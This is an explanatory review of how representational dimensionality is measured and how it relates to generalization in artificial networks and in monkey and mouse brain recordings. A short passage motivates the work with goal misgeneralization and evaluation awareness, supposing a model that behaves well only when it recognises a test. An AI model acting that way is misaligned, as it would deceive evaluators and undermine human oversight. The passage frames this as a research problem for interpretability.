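# Representational dimensionality as a signal of capability and goal generalization in AI models

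## What representational dimensionality is and how it is measured

When a neural network processes an input, the activities of the units in a layer form a list of numbers called the input's representation in that layer. Neuroscientists use the word in much the same way. If they record a few hundred neurons while an animal looks at a picture, the neurons' firing rates are the picture's representation in the recorded area. The dimensionality of a set of representations is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary as the input changes. A layer with 4,096 units could vary in 4,096 independent directions, but the activities of its units tend to rise and fall together, so most of the variation usually lies along far fewer.

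Neuroscientists became interested in dimensionality because neural activity is redundant. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) points out that recorded neurons usually far outnumber the variables that matter in a task. For example, millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex control a few muscles. Machine learning researchers became interested because dimensionality can be measured without labels (right answers supplied by humans). *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) used it to choose between image networks that were also trained without labels. In both fields, some results have since linked good generalization to high dimensionality and others to low dimensionality. These results seem to conflict partly because "dimensionality" refers to several different quantities.

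### From a layer's activity to its spectrum

A layer with n units represents each input as a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A thousand inputs therefore make a cloud of a thousand points. A language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so researchers must choose which vectors to collect. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's vector in the last layer, because it draws on the whole preceding text and determines the model's prediction of what comes next.

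The covariance matrix describes the shape of the cloud. To compute it, one first subtracts each unit's average activity, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. The variance of a unit is then its average squared activity, and the covariance of two units is the average product of their activities. The covariance is positive if the two units tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation. The matrix is the n-by-n table of these variances and covariances.

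Suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If we plot their activations against each other, the points form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, with variance 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. These two directions are uncorrelated, and the first carries 90% of the total variance, which is still 2. For n units, there are n such perpendicular directions, called principal directions. The variances along them are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, written λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ from largest to smallest, and this list is called the spectrum. The cloud of points is close to a ball if the eigenvalues are similar, and becomes more stretched and flattened as the spectrum gets steeper.

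A dimension count made without subtracting the average would largely reflect what all the representations share, and only weakly how they differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines claims that language models' answers are too similar, applies these measures to text embeddings and notes that the average direction dominates the spectrum when the average is not subtracted.

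### Counting the directions

The algebraic rank of the covariance matrix is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It is of little use on real data because even slight noise makes every eigenvalue nonzero. Researchers commonly count the directions needed to explain a chosen share of the variance instead, often 80%, but Jazayeri and Ostojic note that this threshold differs between studies. Two other measures don't need a threshold.

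The participation ratio is the squared sum of the spectrum divided by the sum of its squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. For the two correlated units above, it is 4/3.28, or about 1.2. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio, which is why Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count and a lower bound on the rank. They also repeat a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is k, the k largest directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

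Effective rank comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that could take values between the whole numbers. One divides each eigenvalue by the total, so that the shares add up to 1 and behave like probabilities, then takes the exponential of their entropy:

pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − pₙ ln pₙ)

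Entropy is largest when all the shares are equal and zero when one direction accounts for the total. Taking its exponential gives a number of directions between 1 and the rank.

*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) shows that the effective rank and the participation ratio belong to one family of measures. Each measure is the number of directions of equal variance that would have the same entropy as the actual spectrum, but each uses a different kind of entropy. The effective rank weights each direction's share of the variance in proportion to its size. The participation ratio squares the shares, which gives extra weight to the large ones, so it never exceeds the effective rank. The extreme member of the family, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, ignores how the remaining variance is distributed.

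For example, the variances (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) sum to 8, and their participation ratio is 64/20 = 3.2. The first variance is 1/2 of the total and the other four are 1/8 each. The entropy of these shares is ln 4, so the effective rank is 4.0, while the rank is 5.

| Measure | Value for the spectrum (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 5 |
| RankMe, from singular values | 4.8 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 4.0 |
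| Directions needed for 80% of the variance | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 |
| Total variance divided by the largest | 2 |

The second row reflects the use of one name, RankMe, for two calculations that can give different values for the same cloud. Garrido and colleagues apply the entropy formula to the singular values of the matrix of representations. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the variances, here 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Taking square roots narrows the gap between large and small values, which raises the count to 4.8. Li and colleagues compute RankMe from the variances themselves, which gives 4.0.

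Even the direction of a change can depend on the measure. If training moved the spectrum from (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2, 1, 0), the participation ratio would rise from 3.2 to 3.8 while the effective rank fell from 4.0 to 3.9. The two measures give different weight to the leading directions becoming more equal and the weakest one vanishing. Large changes usually move both measures the same way, but a claim that dimensionality rose or fell slightly is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

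A different approach describes how fast the spectrum falls. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, observed that in image networks the eigenvalues often follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

so that a plot of log variance against log rank order is close to a straight line with slope −α. With α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A larger exponent therefore means a lower dimensionality. Earlier recordings from the visual cortex of mice had given an exponent near 1, and *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar value in macaques, though from only 166 neurons.

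Using the exponent α requires assuming that the spectrum follows a power law, which the other measures do not require. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that RankMe, for example, can be computed for a spectrum of any form. The advantage of α is that it does not grow with the size of the layer, whereas the participation ratio can. A spectrum with α = 1 has a participation ratio of about 16 in a layer of 100 units and about 34 in a layer of 1,000. Comparisons between small and large models therefore have to account for layer size.

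### A ring in a plane

All the measures so far count straight directions, but a cloud of points may be curved. If points are spaced evenly around a circle on a flat sheet, one number, the angle, can locate any of them. Yet the points vary equally along two perpendicular directions, so their rank, effective rank and participation ratio are all 2. In Jazayeri and Ostojic's terms, the circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2, and the space containing it has an ambient dimension equal to the number of neurons or units. Bending the circle out of the sheet raises the embedding dimension to 3 or more but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1.

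Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from cells in the mouse brain that track which way the animal's head is pointing. The cells' activity lay on a ring of this kind, and the position on the ring matched the direction of the head, but the ring was twisted and spanned many more dimensions than a flat ring would.

The linear dimension can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A solid, cigar-shaped ellipsoid has an intrinsic dimension of 3, because locating a point inside it takes three numbers, but in one of Del Giudice's illustrations such a shape has an effective rank of only 1.5. The two measures can also nearly coincide. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* re-analysed the responses of mouse visual cortex to 2,800 images and found an intrinsic dimension of about 150, close to the participation ratio, which suggests that the cloud of responses has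 little curvature.

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between points, since no formula gives it in terms of the spectrum. The most widely used method in this literature is the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest other points.

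The reason this ratio contains the dimension is short. Suppose the points lie on a d-dimensional surface with roughly constant density around the point in question. Exactly one neighbour is closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The chance that it falls within some smaller radius is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, and in d dimensions a ball with half the radius has 2^(−d) of the volume. On a line, then, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a plane a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. In general the fraction of points with a ratio of at most μ is

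F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The density cancels out, so the points can be more crowded in some places than in others. Rearranging the formula gives −ln(1 − F(μ)) = d ln μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, one computes the ratio μ for every point, sorts the ratios to obtain F, plots −ln(1 − F(μ)) against ln μ and measures the slope.

Facco and colleagues tested this method on 2,500 points from a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space and estimated its dimension as 2.01. For a 14-dimensional cube, the estimate was 14.09. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, the estimate was at first only 6.05, because a few very large ratios tilted the fitted line. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised it to 22.16, and they made this trimming part of the procedure.

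Their work also shows that intrinsic dimension depends on scale. They took a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was the correct 2. With many more, nearest neighbours were so close that noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets researchers see how the estimate changes with distance. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, states that intrinsic dimension has no unique definition. The values of the spectral measures also depend on how many inputs and neurons are sampled.

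### What the number describes

Any of these formulas will accept any table of numbers, and papers apply them to at least four different things.

Researchers most often measure the dimensionality of the whole cloud of representations that a broad set of inputs produces in a layer. They can also measure the cloud that belongs to a single class. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe the responses to dogs of every breed, size and viewing angle as one "object manifold", with its own dimension and radius, and the responses to cats as another. The smaller the manifolds' dimensions and radii, the more classes a linear readout can tell apart.

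The dimensionality of all the points together can change independently of the dimensionality within a single class. The centres of ten classes can span nine directions even when the points within each class hardly vary, so a layer can have high dimensionality overall and very low dimensionality within every class. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes the participation ratio within groups, between group averages and for all the data pooled, and the pooled value need not equal the sum of the other two. Studies of language models involve a similar choice about which tokens to measure together. *Less is More* (2025) distinguishes studies that measure the tokens of a single text from its own method, which samples tokens from an entire dataset, applies TwoNN in the neighbourhood of each sampled token and averages the results.

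Dimensionality can also describe the subspace that carries a single variable. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, activity that prepares a movement and activity that produces it occupy perpendicular subspaces in monkeys' motor cortex, which could keep preparation from triggering the movement. If a variable takes up only one direction in a cloud that has fifty, its presence would hardly change the overall count. Finding that direction requires labels for the variable. Shattering dimensionality and cross-condition generalization, two neuroscience measures of how well linear decoders perform on a set of representations, also require labels.

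Finally, some work measures a network's weights, or the path that the weights take during training. Hadfield treats weight matrices as clouds of points. Other researchers have asked how few parameters of a language model need to vary for it to learn a new task, and they also call the answer an intrinsic dimension. A single paper can use two of these senses of dimensionality. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained small networks to predict what an agent would observe after a move. They computed the participation ratio of the last hidden layer's activity and of the matrix that best maps inputs to targets by linear regression. Both values fell as the moves became longer, but the second describes the task's data and involves no trained network. Claims that link dimensionality to abstraction are mostly about representations, whether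 of the whole cloud, of a class or of a variable. Applying a result about weights to these claims requires a further argument.

### Probes, goals and situational knowledge

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the network, collect its representations and train a linear classifier to read out a chosen variable by comparing a weighted sum of the activities with a threshold. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Jazayeri and Ostojic make the same point about decoders applied to brains. A probe also requires the researcher to know beforehand what to look for and to have labelled examples of it.

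Inputs are out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from the training data. Garrido and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs mostly of single objects, and tested them on inputs that included satellite images.

Goal generalization concerns which objective a model pursues in situations unlike its training. A delivery robot trained only in buildings where the mailroom has a blue door may have learned to find mailrooms or to find blue doors, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. If, in a new building, it heads efficiently for a broom cupboard with a blue door, it is competently pursuing an objective nobody intended, which is called goal misgeneralization.

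Situational knowledge is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained or used by the public. Knowledge of whether the current input is a test is called evaluation awareness. It matters because a model that recognizes tests might behave well only during them.

In both cases, behaviour during training may reveal nothing, and a probe helps only if researchers already suspect a particular goal or piece of knowledge. Representational dimensionality is of interest because researchers can compute it at every stage of training without labels. The question is whether it can show that a model has acquired a goal that will carry over to new situations, or that the model has learned what its own goal is.

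Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating the data leaves the effective rank unchanged. Rotation also does not change the participation ratio, the exponent α or the distances that TwoNN uses. These measures depend on the shape of the data cloud, not on which directions it occupies. Two models could have identical spectra even if the same direction encoded the intended goal in one and an unintended goal in the other. Inferring goals or situational knowledge from dimensionality therefore requires a regular connection between how many directions a network uses and what kind of thing it has learned.

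## Why extra dimensions help separation and shared ones help generalization

Geometry gives one reason to expect such a connection. A linear decoder, such as a researcher's probe or a single unit in the next layer, divides the space of representations with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. When the representations span more dimensions, this boundary can draw more distinctions, but a distinction learned in some situations is often less likely to hold in others.

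### Counting the ways to split a set of points

There are 16 ways to label each of four points + or −, counting the two in which all the labels agree. If the points lie on a line, a single cut can separate the pluses from the minuses in only 8 of the 16. If they lie in a plane, with no three on the same line, a straight line can do it in 14. If they are the corners of a triangular pyramid, a plane can do it in all 16.

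The information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. It holds for points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line, and in three dimensions that no four lie in one plane. For P such points in n dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

L(P, n) = 2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, n)]

where C(P−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P−1. Each extra dimension adds a term to the sum.

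To see where the formula comes from, suppose we know the count for P points and add one more. Every old split remains possible, with the new point on one side or the other. Some old splits now count twice: those whose boundary can move until it touches the new point without disturbing the rest, because a slight nudge then puts that point on either side. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one dimension less of freedom, so there are L(P, n−1) such splits, and

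L(P+1, n) = L(P, n) + L(P, n−1)

In a plane, for example, three points allow 8 splits. A fourth point adds 6, the number of splits that three points on a line allow, for a total of 14. With more dimensions, more of the existing boundaries can be moved to pass through the new point.

A flat boundary can produce every labelling of P points in n dimensions as long as P is at most n + 1, and exactly half of them when P = 2(n + 1). When P is large, the share of labellings it can produce rises abruptly from almost none to almost all as n increases. With 100 points, it can produce about 3.5% of labellings in 40 dimensions, half in 49 and about 99% in 60.

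The n in this count is the embedding dimension of the points, not the number of units in the layer.

### From a square to a tetrahedron

The two labellings that no line can produce for four points in a plane matter in practice. Suppose a network sees pictures that differ in two binary variables: a is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and b is +1 for day and −1 for night. The four combinations are the conditions. Let the network represent each one by the point

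(a, b, h·ab)

The product ab is +1 when a and b have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, and h ≥ 0 sets how strongly the network represents the product. The three coordinates need not correspond to individual units, because what follows also holds if the points are rotated so that every unit responds to a mixture of the variables.

At h = 0 the points are the corners of a square. A linear decoder can read a from the first coordinate and b from the second, but it cannot read their exclusive-or, which groups dogs by day with cats by night, and dogs by night with cats by day. The decoder's output is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. The two conditions in each group are opposite corners of the square, so their weighted sums cancel and their outputs add up to twice the constant. Since this total is the same for both groups, the outputs cannot all be positive in one group and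 all negative in the other.

Any h above zero lifts one pair of opposite corners and lowers the other, and the sign of the third coordinate then gives the exclusive-or directly. At h = 1 all four points are equally far apart and form a regular tetrahedron. The variances along the three directions are 1, 1 and h², so the participation ratio is

PR = (2 + h²)² / (2 + h⁴)

It rises from 2 for the square to about 2.45 at h = 0.5 and 3 for the tetrahedron.

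Shattering dimensionality measures this gain. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes it as how many splits of the conditions a linear decoder can read out. The paper computes it as the decoder's average accuracy over all balanced splits, which put half the conditions in each group. Four conditions have three balanced splits: a, b and the exclusive-or. A linear decoder can read out two of them from the square and all three from the tetrahedron. The shortfall grows quickly with the number of variables. Three binary variables give eight conditions and 35 balanced splits, and if the conditions sit at the corners of a cube, a linear decoder can read out only 7.

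Shattering dimensionality does not weight directions by their variance. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it can be high even when a few principal directions describe a set of representations well. At h = 0.1, for example, the participation ratio is only 2.02, but a decoder can read all three splits when there is no noise. With noise, whether it can read all three depends on whether h is large compared with the noise along the third direction.

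### Testing a decoder where it has not been trained

Now train a decoder to tell dogs from cats using daytime pictures only. It sees two conditions, (1, 1, h) and (−1, 1, −h), and the natural boundary lies halfway between them. Its weights are proportional to the difference of the two points, which is (1, 0, h). Applied at night, where b = −1, it gives

1·a + 0·b + h·(h·ab) = a(1 − h²)

The output has the right sign if h is less than 1. At h = 1, it is zero for both animals, so the decoder does no better than chance. Above 1, the sign is wrong, so the decoder classifies dogs as cats.

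This happens because the training pictures were all taken in daytime, when a and ab are equal. The decoder therefore relies on each in proportion to how strongly the network represents it. At night, ab is the opposite of a. The delivery robot trained only in buildings with blue mailroom doors faces the same ambiguity.

Cross-condition generalization is a decoder's accuracy on conditions absent from its training. Bernardi and colleagues introduced the measure under that name in a study of monkeys, and they average it over the possible choices of training and test conditions. They say a variable is in an abstract format when its cross-condition generalization is significantly higher than it would be if the same conditions lay at random positions. The test conditions are new to the decoder but not necessarily to the animal or network, so Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that using the score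 to predict behaviour in truly new situations requires an assumption.

Ordinary decoding accuracy does not measure this. A decoder trained on all four conditions would learn the weights (1, 0, 0) and decode the value of a correctly at every value of h, even where the daytime decoder fails.

The table gives both kinds of accuracy with random noise (standard deviation 0.5) added to each coordinate. The exclusive-or decoder uses the third coordinate, and the participation ratio is calculated from the four points without noise.

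| h | Participation ratio | Accuracy for the exclusive-or | Accuracy for a at night, after daytime training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 84% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 2.89 | 95% | 71% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 98% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 2.90 | 99% | 29% |

At h = 0.5 both accuracies are high, so high dimensionality and abstraction can coexist. At h = 0.8 and h = 1.2 the participation ratios are almost identical, but the decoder usually carries over in one case and usually reverses in the other. The participation ratio doesn't depend on which variable each direction carries, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

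A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions that separate a variable's two values in different conditions. In the example, the direction from cat to dog is (1, 0, h) by day and (1, 0, −h) at night. The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²), which is 1 for the square (h = 0), 0.6 at h = 0.5 and 0 for the tetrahedron (h = 1). The more closely the two directions align, the better a decoder trained in one condition works in the other.

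Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of distortions of the square leaves both measures high. The example suggests a reason. Suppose we push each corner a distance d out of the plane of the square, in a direction of its own that is perpendicular to the other three pushes. Apart from its overall size, the resulting shape is the one above with

h = d / √(4 + d²)

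which stays below 1 however large d becomes. Even when the pushes are as long as the sides of the square (d = 2), h is only about 0.71. Unrelated distortions of this kind never reverse the decoder, although large ones weaken it. A reversal requires the network to represent the combination ab more strongly than it represents a itself.

Shared directions save more dimensions and training conditions as the number of variables grows. Ten binary variables produce 1,024 conditions. If each variable has its own direction, as in the square, the representation needs only ten dimensions. Without noise, a decoder for one variable can then learn it from two conditions and apply it correctly to the other 1,022. Making every possible split of the conditions readable would take 1,023 dimensions. The labels of any 1,023 conditions would then not determine the label of the last one, because a flat boundary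 could put it on either side.

In the most extreme form of sharing, a representation maps all dogs to one point and all cats to another. Its participation ratio is 1, and the distinction between dogs and cats generalizes perfectly, but a decoder cannot read anything else from it. Low dimensionality therefore helps generalization only for the variables that the remaining directions encode.

### Learning a new class from a few examples

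So far, each point has represented a whole condition, with noise as the only source of variation. Members of a real class also differ from one another, and this variation can help a network learn new classes if it spreads over many dimensions.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out how well a simple learner can tell two new classes apart after seeing m examples of each. One of their pairs is coatis and numbats, two kinds of mammal. The network stays fixed throughout. The learner averages the representations of the m coatis into a prototype, does the same for the numbats, and assigns each new picture to the nearer prototype. This rule amounts to a linear decoder whose weights are the difference between the prototypes. The predicted error on class a, when the alternative is class b, is

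error = H(SNR_a)

SNR_a = ½ × [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(m·D_a) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²]

H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, so a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 means an error of 50%, a ratio of 1 means 16% and a ratio of 2 means 2%. The formula keeps only the dominant terms, and its symbols have the following meanings:

- R_a and R_b are the radii of the two classes, a measure of how far their members lie from the class centre.
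- Δx₀ is the vector between the two class centres, divided by R_a. Its squared length ‖Δx₀‖² is the signal.
- D_a is the participation ratio of class a alone.
- U_a and U_b list the principal directions of each class, scaled by how much the class varies along them. The products with Δx₀ measure how much of that variation lies along the line between the centres.

The term with the radii describes a bias. If class a is more spread out than the other class, the term is negative and the error on class a rises. More examples reduce this bias.

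Dimensionality enters through the term 1/(m·D_a), which comes from the error in the prototype. An average of a few coatis misses the true centre of the class by a random amount in a random direction. A new coati also deviates from the centre. If the class varies in only two or three directions, the two deviations will often point the same way or opposite ways, which makes the new coati look much closer to the prototype or much farther from it than it should. If the class varies in many directions, the two deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the distances from new coatis to the prototype vary much less and cause fewer errors.

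If the radii are equal and no variation lies along the line between the centres, the formula reduces to

SNR = ½ ‖Δx₀‖² √(m·D)

so doubling the dimensionality of the classes is worth as much as doubling the number of examples. Suppose that m is 5 and ‖Δx₀‖² is 0.2. The predicted error is 31% if D is 5, 16% if D is 20 and 2% if D is 80.

This advantage applies when learning from few examples. As m grows, each prototype approaches its true centre, and every term divided by m disappears. The remaining term, ‖Δx₀·U_a‖², is the variation of the test pictures along the line between the centres, which more examples cannot remove. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a student project by Kishida, derives the shift from one regime to the other. In its simulations, the theory fitted well while errors in the prototypes dominated, but it overestimated the classification error once there were many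 examples. Unlike the prototype rule, a better linear decoder can tilt its boundary to avoid directions in which the classes vary.

### Separating many known classes

For classes that a network already knows, another theory favours low dimensionality. It starts from the full set of representations of P classes and asks how small a space can hold them while still letting a flat boundary separate them. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, give the answer as a critical number of neurons:

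N_crit = P·D / [Ψ(1 + R⁻²)]

N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes have at least a 50% chance of remaining linearly separable after the representations are randomly projected. A smaller N_crit means the classes are easier to separate. Dividing the number of classes, P, by N_crit gives the manifold capacity, which is the number of classes that can be linearly separated per dimension.

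The other symbols describe anchor points, the points that determine the best boundary. For a given labelling of the classes, the boundary depends on at most one anchor point per class, which lies in the class or in the region its members enclose. This point moves as the labels and the other classes change. D is the effective number of directions in which it moves, and R is the size of these movements relative to the distance of the class centre from the origin. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the classes shrink without becoming easier to separate.

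With P = 100, R = 1 and Ψ = 1, classes with D = 10 need 500 neurons and classes with D = 5 need 250. Halving the radius to R = 0.5 lowers the number for D = 10 to 200. Chung and Abbott stress that different combinations can give the same capacity. Here, classes with D = 25 and R = 0.5 need 500 neurons, as do those with D = 10 and R = 1.

If every class shrinks to a single point, R⁻² grows without limit, but Ψ falls towards 0, which keeps the result finite. For randomly placed points with random labels, N_crit approaches P/2, Cover's halfway mark, at which a flat boundary can produce half of all labellings.

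### Why both theories can be right

Putting the same classes into both formulas makes the conflict concrete. Suppose that each class is a sphere whose members vary equally in D directions, that the class centres are unrelated, and that ‖Δx₀‖² is 0.2 as before. The radius in the capacity formula is then about 3.2. Taking Ψ as 1 for simplicity gives these values:

| Dimensionality of each class | Error on a new class after 5 examples | Neurons needed to separate 100 known classes |
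|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | about 450 |
| 20 | 16% | about 1,800 |
| 80 | 2% | about 7,300 |

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) compare the two theories in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* and note that they favour opposite dimensionalities. The theories are compatible because they concern different tasks. Capacity concerns classes already learned, where every member of each class is given and the boundary must put all of them on the correct side. A class represented as a sphere extends a full radius in each of its D directions, so each additional direction is another in which some member could cross the boundary, and the decoder's weights have to avoid that direction.

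Few-shot error is the average error on the remaining members of a new class after the learner has seen only a few, so rare extreme members hardly affect it. If the class's radius R stays the same while the number of directions D it varies along grows, the typical deviation along any one direction shrinks to R/√D. The extreme deviation, which limits capacity, is still R.

The two theories also measure D differently. In the few-shot formula, D is the participation ratio of the whole class, while in the capacity formula it describes only the anchor points. The two values agree for ideal spheres but can differ for real classes. Cover's argument and the square-and-tetrahedron example concern a different quantity, the dimensionality of all the representations together, which can be high even when D is low.

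Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, extended the few-shot theory from objects to abstract rules, such as "the shape stays constant", that networks had not seen in training. For both objects and rules, if training reduces the dimensionality within classes without changing their radii or the distances between them, the network can separate more of the classes it already knows but needs more examples to learn a new one. Sorscher and colleagues call this a design trade-off and leave open how neural circuits resolve it.

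## Evidence from recordings of brain activity

Neuroscientists have studied this trade-off by recording neurons while monkeys, mice and people solve tasks. Most of this work concerns the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules, and the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. *The dimensionality of neural representations for control* (Badre, Bhandari and colleagues, 2021) reviews the prefrontal recordings and treats dimensionality as the property that sets the balance between separating situations and generalizing across them. The balance depends on the task, the stage of training and the moment within a trial.

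### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of variables. For example, a neuron might fire strongly for a particular picture only when that picture comes first in a sequence. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different pictures in sequence from a set of four. After a delay, it had to either judge whether a second sequence matched the first or look at the two pictures in their original order. The twelve possible ordered pairs and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

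If every neuron responded to one variable, or to a weighted sum of several, the 24 average responses could span at most seven directions: three for the first picture, three for the second and one for the kind of test. Further directions require nonlinear mixing, in which a neuron's response to a combination of variables differs from the sum of its responses to each one. The product ab, which turned the square into a tetrahedron, is the simplest example.

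Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality by labelling the 24 conditions + or − in many arbitrary ways, counting the labellings that a linear decoder could reproduce, and inferring the number of dimensions from that count. The estimate was close to the maximum possible for 24 conditions. It fell sharply on trials in which the monkey made a mistake, although a decoder could still identify which pictures the monkey had seen.

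### A hidden context

These results left open whether such a population can also hold variables in an abstract format. Bernardi and colleagues studied two monkeys that saw one of four fractal images on each trial and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a drink. For the other two, it only avoided a time-out. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them. The monkeys had to infer the current set of rules, called the context, from recent outcomes.

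They did infer it. After a switch they usually got the first image wrong, but they performed above chance on each of the other three the first time it appeared under the new rules. Accuracy soon settled at about 90%.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to the context, the value (whether a correct response earns a drink) and the action. The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Because the electrodes recorded only a few neurons at a time, Bernardi and colleagues built artificial trials by combining the spike counts of neurons from separate trials of the same condition. For each split, they measured ordinary decoding accuracy and cross-condition generalization.

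They did this in two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended before the neurons could respond to the new image, so its value and action are those of the previous trial. The second began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Shattering dimensionality before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
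| Abstract variables before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fall in cross-condition generalization for context on error trials | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Fall in ordinary decoding accuracy for context on error trials | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

Before the image appeared, a decoder could read most of the 35 splits in every area, but very few were in an abstract format. In the hippocampus, for example, it could read the previous action only in conditions it had been trained on.

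The eight points formed a shape with more dimensions than a box with one side each for context, value and action. Bernardi and colleagues simulated such boxes, choosing the sides to reproduce the measured cross-condition generalization. Shattering dimensionality stayed below the measured value in all 100 simulations for each area. The extra dimensions were still few enough that the abstract variables kept their shared directions.

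After the image appeared, all three areas represented value and action in an abstract format. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did not represent context abstractly, although an ordinary decoder could identify it with about 90% accuracy. At this point, the monkey had to combine context with the image to choose an action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this nonlinear mixing raised the dimensionality, but leave open whether it also explains why context was no longer abstract.

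The recordings confirmed that shattering dimensionality can be high even when a count based on principal directions is low, most clearly before the image appeared. A researcher who looked only at the spectrum would have underestimated how many distinctions a decoder could read.

The same tests were run on an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4, so the right answer was known. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, only those two had cross-condition generalization significantly above chance in the network's last hidden layer. Ordinary decoders could read all 35, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Cross-condition generalization therefore showed which splits the network had learned to report, whereas shattering dimensionality did not.

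### What error trials can show

On error trials, cross-condition generalization for context fell significantly in all three areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the context representation, and not just its presence, was related to performance. The sizes of the falls support this less clearly than the significance tests do, because decoding accuracy in the two frontal areas fell almost as much as generalization. That fall was not significant because the decoding estimates were about three times as variable.

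A monkey can also make an error because it has the wrong context in mind. Its activity would then lie near a point for the other context, and a decoder scored against the true context would be marked wrong. If this happens on only some error trials, averaging them with the others moves the points for the two contexts closer together. Decoding accuracy, generalization and dimensionality could then all fall even if the brain's arrangement of the contexts had not changed.

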